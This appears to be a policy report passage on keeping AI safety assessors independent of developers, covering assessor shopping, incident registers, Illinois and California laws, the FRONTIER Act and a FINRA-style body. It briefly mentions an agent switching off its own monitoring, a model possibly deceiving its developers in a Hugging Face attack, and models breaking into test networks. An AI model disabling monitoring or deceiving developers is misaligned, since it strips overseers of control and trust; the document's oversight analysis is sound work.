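METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced a joint report, which is efficient but doesn't show what each team would have concluded alone. If each had written a short draft before they discussed their findings, the drafts would have shown how far they agreed.

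The strongest evidence that assessors differ comes from banking. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose which comes next. Sumit Agarwal and three other economists found in 2014 that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. Both groups examined the same banks, so differences between the examiners must explain most of the gap. AI authorities could also alternate assessors, and learn which ones are lenient without paying for two assessments at once.

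### Scarce experts, gaps and the mildest assessor

The shortage of skilled people is the best argument for a single body. Suppose a country has 12 people who can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and a thorough test needs eight. A single body could run that test, but if the 12 were split evenly between two bodies, neither would have enough people to do it well. Laffont advises developing countries, where trained regulators are scarce, to start with fairly centralised regulation and divide it later, once they have built up expertise. Rich countries are short of AI assessors for different reasons, but the same advice would suit them.

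Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise, and Charnock and colleagues expect that embedded assessments will involve several organisations as the assessments grow in scope. A consortium can share an office, a security system and a single agreement with the developer. But if its members must agree on one report, the majority may leave out a minority's concern, so each member should keep the right to publish a dissent.

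Dividing monitoring work by type of risk can leave gaps. Suppose a model could help someone obtain a dangerous virus by breaking into the ordering system of a company that makes DNA. The biology assessor gives the model no hacking tools, and the cyber assessor's practice network contains no DNA company. Both reports could be accurate and reassuring even though nobody had tested the combination. Dividing the work by developer leaves a different gap, because an odd event at one company may look trivial until someone learns that it also happened at another.

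Having several assessors can also let a developer choose among them, which may be worse than having a single assessor. In the worked example, a single assessor clears 30% of dangerous models. Assuming that assessors' errors are independent, 51% get through if a developer can take a rejected model to a second assessor and needs only one approval. With five assessors, the most that Connecticut may select, the figure would be 83%. Nobody has to be dishonest or even unusually lenient for this to happen. If two assessors must both approve, only 9% get through, so the approval rule matters more than the number of assessors.

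Companies do shop for regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, then America's largest mortgage lender, changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, would supervise it. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. Because British and American testing remains voluntary, AI developers can similarly share models first with whichever government asks the fewest questions. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. This would stop developers from using one assessor's contract to bargain for easier terms with another, as OpenAI could have done in November when it negotiated different terms with four organisations, but they could still choose the assessor with the mildest methods.

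Assessors may disagree even when nobody has chosen them for the result they were likely to give. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Months later, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency relied on published studies, including some of commercial weedkillers with other ingredients. The food safety authority also considered unpublished industry studies, and it assessed glyphosate without the other ingredients. Many people learned only that the experts disagreed, and campaigners on each side quoted the agency they preferred.

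### How several assessors can coordinate

A lead assessor can remove much of the waste. It would arrange one timetable with the developer, pass on every team's requests and keep a list of risks with a named body responsible for each, including combinations such as hacking and biology. The list would show any risk that no body was covering before the model's release. The lead should have no power over the other assessors' findings and should not see them until they are final, or it would become a single monitor in practice. The European Medicines Agency has long appointed two national teams to assess each new medicine, with one in the lead, before a committee settles on a single opinion.

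Pouget and colleagues, writing about international scientific reports on AI, argue that no single institution can be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They propose two separate reports, linked by written agreements, observers and some shared advisers. They warn that too close a link could slow down or compromise the more independent report. Close links carry the same risk for bodies that test models. Shared staff would help two such bodies understand each other's methods, but also make them more likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

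A shared incident register would help people spot problems that nobody can recognise from one case. If an assessor at a developer saw an agent switch off its own monitoring, the assessor could record the date, the type of system, what the agent did and how someone noticed. Entries would use a code in place of the developer's name to preserve the barriers between rivals, and a small staff with access to the names could look for patterns.

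The register should also list every assessment before it begins, along with the assessor, the model and the planned tests. A developer could then no longer hide a bad result by dropping the assessor that produced it, because anyone could ask about the missing report. Leading medical journals introduced a similar safeguard in 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients.

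Brundage and colleagues want reports to share a structure covering scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and to state one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. These levels would help an official weigh two conflicting reports when only one team had read the training records. Even with a shared report format, assessors should use different methods, because if they all run the same tests they will miss the same dangers.

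Assessors also need to agree on a rule for handling disagreements before anyone has a result to defend. Suppose two assessors test the same model, and it breaks into the practice network in 12 of 40 attempts for one and 6 of 40 for the other. The results fall on opposite sides of the 20% threshold, but if both teams ran the same test, chance could easily explain the difference. They should then combine their 80 attempts, which gives a success rate of 22.5%, and run more.

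If the teams ran different tests, their results should not be averaged, because a model that breaks in by one method is able to break in, however often it fails by another. The second team should therefore try to reproduce the first team's success. If it can't, the two should exchange logs and look for the reason.

If AI assessors still disagree after a fixed period, perhaps ten days, they could follow an EU rule. When the EU's food safety authority and another EU scientific body disagree on a matter of substance, the law requires them to either resolve the dispute or publish a joint document explaining what they disagree about and where the data are uncertain. AI assessors could send a similar document to the decision authority, which would keep the stricter safeguards in place until it had decided.

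## Checking whether a law or agreement separates the roles

A law can describe an assessor as independent and still let the developer choose it, pay it and edit its report. To find out who really holds each power, a reader can put eight questions to the text:

1. Who appoints the assessor, and who can dismiss it?
2. Who pays, and can the payer stop paying after an unfavorable report?
3. Who sets the criteria, including what result counts as dangerous?
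4. Who controls access to models, records and staff?
5. Who controls publication, including redactions?
6. Who receives the full findings, and when?
7. Who must act on them, and by what date?
8. Who checks the assessor's work, and can they disqualify it?

For each question, the reader should write down the name of a body and the sentence that gives it the power, noting whether the sentence uses "shall" or "may". If the text does not assign the power to anyone, the developer usually holds it.

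It also helps to imagine everyone doing the least that the text requires. If a developer could then release a dangerous model without anyone outside the company finding out, the separation isn't worth much.

### The American laws and proposals

Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. One, *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate IVOs, according to the text on GovBuddy. The other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must register by 2029.

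The federal FRONTIER Act (also called the FRONTIER AI Act) is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committees on 23 July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill's third-party reviews.

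The table also covers the White House Accord that developers signed in September and the standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July. For the Accord, "not reported" means press accounts of its terms mention no rule on the point.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers | White House Accord | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
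| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, with designation rules due by 2028 | Bill in House committees | Voluntary pledge | Proposal |
| Who appoints the assessor? | The developer | The company, if it wants an assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | No choice: one body would review all models |
| Who pays? | The developer, but not according to results | The company may, but not according to results | Probably the developer | Not reported | Industry |
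| Who sets the criteria? | The developer, under headings in the Act | IVOs propose methods; the state sets criteria for IVOs | The Commerce Department sets minimums; IVOs judge adequacy | Not reported | The body |
| Who controls access? | The auditor has a right to necessary materials | The company | The IVO has a right to materials, staff and systems | Not reported | The developer at first; details undecided |
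| Who controls publication? | The developer, with limits on redaction | No duty to publish findings | The developer, but Commerce can review redactions | Not reported | Undecided |
| Who receives the full findings? | The developer | The company | Commerce and the developer, at the same time | Not reported | Undecided |
| Who must act? | Nobody has to adopt recommendations | Nobody | The developer must reply within 14 days | A board committee is to review compliance | Undecided |
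| Who checks the assessor? | Nobody in particular | A state agency | Commerce, with yearly reports from the GAO | Not reported | A government agency, if it follows FINRA |

Wherever private assessors do the work, the company being assessed chooses its own assessor. None of these arrangements assigns assessors centrally, a practice that helped make auditors honest in Gujarat. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the findings, but an assessor that reports unfavorable ones can still lose the next contract.

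The Illinois and California laws have opposite gaps. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor but doesn't set up a body to license auditors. California will vet IVOs and can suspend them for conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses, but no company has to use one. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and funding, but not on what it found. A developer could fill both gaps by hiring a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit, and Illinois lawmakers could make this compulsory once California has a list.

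California's registry may impose some discipline on AI auditors. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* describes a ban on conflicts of interest and a state process for handling misconduct reports, though it is a machine-generated summary of a March version of the bill.

Other states have been more tentative. Kalkar and colleagues report that Virginia has commissioned a study of IVOs, while an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license that the attorney general could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Connecticut's pilot lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. California also makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in court. These rules encourage companies to volunteer, but they also make a favorable report more valuable to the company that pays for it.

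The White House Accord gives developers the most discretion. They would appoint both the auditor and the board committee that reviews compliance, and they could withdraw without breaking a law. An auditor hired on the last permitted day, 31 December, would have only a month to inform the committee's first review.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside review. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

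At least every six months, the IVO would report its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether the plan was adequate. Fines for breaking these rules could reach $1 million a day. This process is much closer to a working escalation ladder than anything in the other columns.

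The bill's safety standard is less satisfactory. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the IVO has to judge whether they do. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model broke into the practice network in 12 of 40 attempts and that releasing it would cause an expected loss of $300 million. If one expects $400 million in benefits and the other expects $200 million, only the first would approve the safeguards. The bill therefore relies on a private company chosen by the developer to make a judgement that belongs with the decision authority.

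The bill also does less about dangers that fall short of an emergency. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and an IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. But if the danger were less urgent, a developer could reply in writing on time, reject the IVO's advice and leave the danger in place, unless later regulations prevented this. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to push companies to fix problems early.

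The licensing rules would give IVOs a reason to report those problems. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The bill shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the licence is the main thing they could lose. Commerce could also order a further assessment to check the first one's findings.

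All of this depends on an under secretary whom the commerce secretary would appoint, in a department that also promotes American business. The annual GAO report on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry would help, but it would not cover the officials who license them. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Illinois protects safety staff who report violations, so a federal law could remove that protection even as it strengthened the audits.

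### Working through an Illinois audit

The Illinois Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not tie it to a release, so a developer can lawfully release a model months before the auditor reports. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards for any model that breaks into the practice network in more than 20% of attempts. In January 2028 the developer hires an auditor. In March it releases a model and publishes a summary of its own tests, in which the model succeeded in 15% of attempts. The auditor reports in November, and the developer posts a redacted copy of the report in December, nine months after the release.

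The auditor has a good chance of catching a broken promise, because the developer must let it read unredacted versions of everything the Act requires the developer to publish, along with any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor could discover that the developer never ran the test, or that the logged result was 30%, not 15%. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. thezvi criticised OpenAI's November agreements for lacking this kind of check.

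The audit may also cover some misleading claims, because the same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could therefore object if the company described a quick test as exhaustive.

The audit is much less likely to show that the framework is too weak. The developer chose the 20% threshold and could raise it to 35%, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A model with a 30% success rate would then comply. The auditor's recommendations also concern how to improve compliance, so an auditor who thought 35% was reckless would have no obvious place to say so.

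The auditor could also miss a weak test. The Act gives the auditor access to materials but, unlike the FRONTIER Act, does not mention access to staff or systems. If poor instructions held the model's score to 15%, the auditor could confirm that the developer had recorded the score accurately without learning that a better test would give 30%. The developer may also ban note-taking and make the auditor read everything on its premises, which protects secrets but makes it harder for colleagues to catch the auditor's mistakes.

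State officials would see less than the auditor. The developer sends them the redacted report, and the law allows redactions even if they ask for access to the report itself. Another section exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. But the audit provisions give officials no simple way to demand one. The attorney general might have to open an investigation to read the evidence for a violation.

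Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The rules for large developers start at $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty would always be less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue, and a company might worry more about bad publicity.

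The Act's rule on conflicts of interest bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, but it does not define "financial interest". Accenture could argue that it has no financial interest in Anthropic even though it sells AI services alongside the company. The audit report must at least disclose conflicts of interest and name everyone who worked on the audit.

Incident reports would not fill all these gaps. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but under the Illinois definition a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. July's attack on Hugging Face had no reported casualties, though it might still qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model.

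Illinois could improve its existing audit by giving auditors the right to interview staff and having them send the full report directly to the attorney general. It could also let the state's emergency management agency assign the auditors. That agency may already charge large developers a shared fee to cover administering the Act, and lawmakers could extend the fee to pay for audits.

### How FINRA works and what would carry over

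Hassabis's proposal would remove the fault that the other arrangements share, because no developer could choose its assessor. Similarly, a brokerage firm can't choose its FINRA examiner or avoid FINRA by hiring someone else.

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation. Congress authorised associations of this kind in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the largest of them merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Firms that trade securities with the public generally have to join, pay its fees and follow its rules. They elect seven of its governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms. But public governors must outnumber industry governors.

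The SEC supervises nearly everything FINRA does. It must approve most new FINRA rules before they take effect, and it can amend existing ones. It also inspects FINRA and can remove a FINRA director who fails, without a good reason, to enforce the rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Congress could copy FINRA's compulsory membership, shared fees, outside approval of rules and right of appeal. Until it made membership compulsory, a developer that disliked its results could leave. If five developers shared the costs equally, each departure would remove 20% of the budget. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it depends much less on any one of them. Five developers could also agree on what they wanted from the monitoring body far more easily than thousands of brokers could.

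An AI body would need a supervisor as well. The SEC had regulated securities for four years when Congress created the system in 1938, but no federal agency yet has a similar role in AI. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the heads of any new agency with power over developers. Private status might protect the body's own staff from dismissal, but it would not protect them from a supervisor who wanted a particular result.

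Another difference, according to Nguyen and colleagues, is that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every developer's models would attract foreign spies. They also think the science of testing is too immature for the body to certify a model based on one set of results. They would instead have it certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and describe its early findings as provisional.

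Giving a private AI standards body the power to block a model's release would raise a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use that much government power without supervision. An AI standards body would probably need a government agency to confirm its decision to block a release. That would separate assessment from decision-making only if the agency had enough expertise to disagree with the standards body.

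FINRA's record shows that structure alone does not guarantee effective oversight. A review it commissioned after the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud came to light in 2009 found that FINRA or its predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Its examiners had the formal powers they needed to question Stanford's brokerage firm but did not pursue the warnings effectively.

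Hassabis's plan could still become policy. Nguyen and colleagues note that, three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. If officials publish a draft, the points to check are access, publication and who must act, which Hassabis's version leaves largely open.

### Signs that separation exists only on paper

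Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation can look formally independent while taking place largely on developers' terms. A well-written law or agreement makes this less likely, but ruling it out requires checking the record of what people did. Five warning signs are fairly easy for outsiders to spot, though each can have an innocent explanation.

Reports may keep arriving after the models they cover have gone on sale. To confirm that this matters, an investigator would need to know when the assessor received the final version of the model, when the decision-maker received the findings and when the developer approved the release. The publication date isn't enough, because a decision-maker may have read a confidential draft early enough to act on it, while the public version was held back until engineers had fixed a flaw. Some reports, including the Illinois audits, also cover a company's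 conduct over a year rather than a particular release.

An assessor that has never published an unfavorable finding may have assessed only safe models, especially if it has done few assessments. Suppose 10% of models have a serious problem and a competent assessor catches 70% of those problems. It would then report a problem in 7% of its assessments, and would have about a 23% chance of finding none in 20 assessments and a 1.3% chance of finding none in 60. Registering assessments in advance would reveal any missing reports. If none were missing, inspectors could rerun a sample of the tests to see whether the assessor was overlooking problems.

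When a developer drops an assessor soon after criticism, the contract, the draft report and managers' messages about the decision can help show whether the criticism was the reason. A decision made before the draft was written is probably innocent. The developer may have needed different skills, or the assessor may have reached the end of a fixed term or chosen to leave. The decision would look much more suspicious if managers had planned to renew the contract until they read the draft, or if they regularly renewed lenient assessors and replaced critical ones. The developer can prevent some suspicion by announcing the length of each appointment at the start.

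Unexplained redactions are harder to judge, because a full explanation can reveal the secret. Illinois therefore requires developers to describe and justify redactions only as far as the concern behind them permits. Developers must also keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. Someone with clearance could compare it with the redacted version and note whether the missing passages contain attack methods and trade secrets, or mostly criticism. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal and participating state officials could ask the Commerce Department to make this comparison within 30 days.

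Recommendations may also go unanswered. A log should record when the assessor sent each one, who received it, when they replied and what they changed. If the log contains no replies, the developer may still have fixed the problem quietly, or replaced the model before the recommendation mattered. The assessor can check by repeating the test or inspecting the new safeguard. The FRONTIER Act would create a good log of this kind, but the public might not see the replies. Developers would have to publish the IVO's report with its recommendations, but their replies would go to the IVO and then to Commerce, and the Act wouldn't require their publication. If the published report included the replies, outsiders could see whether a developer had answered its assessor or ignored it.
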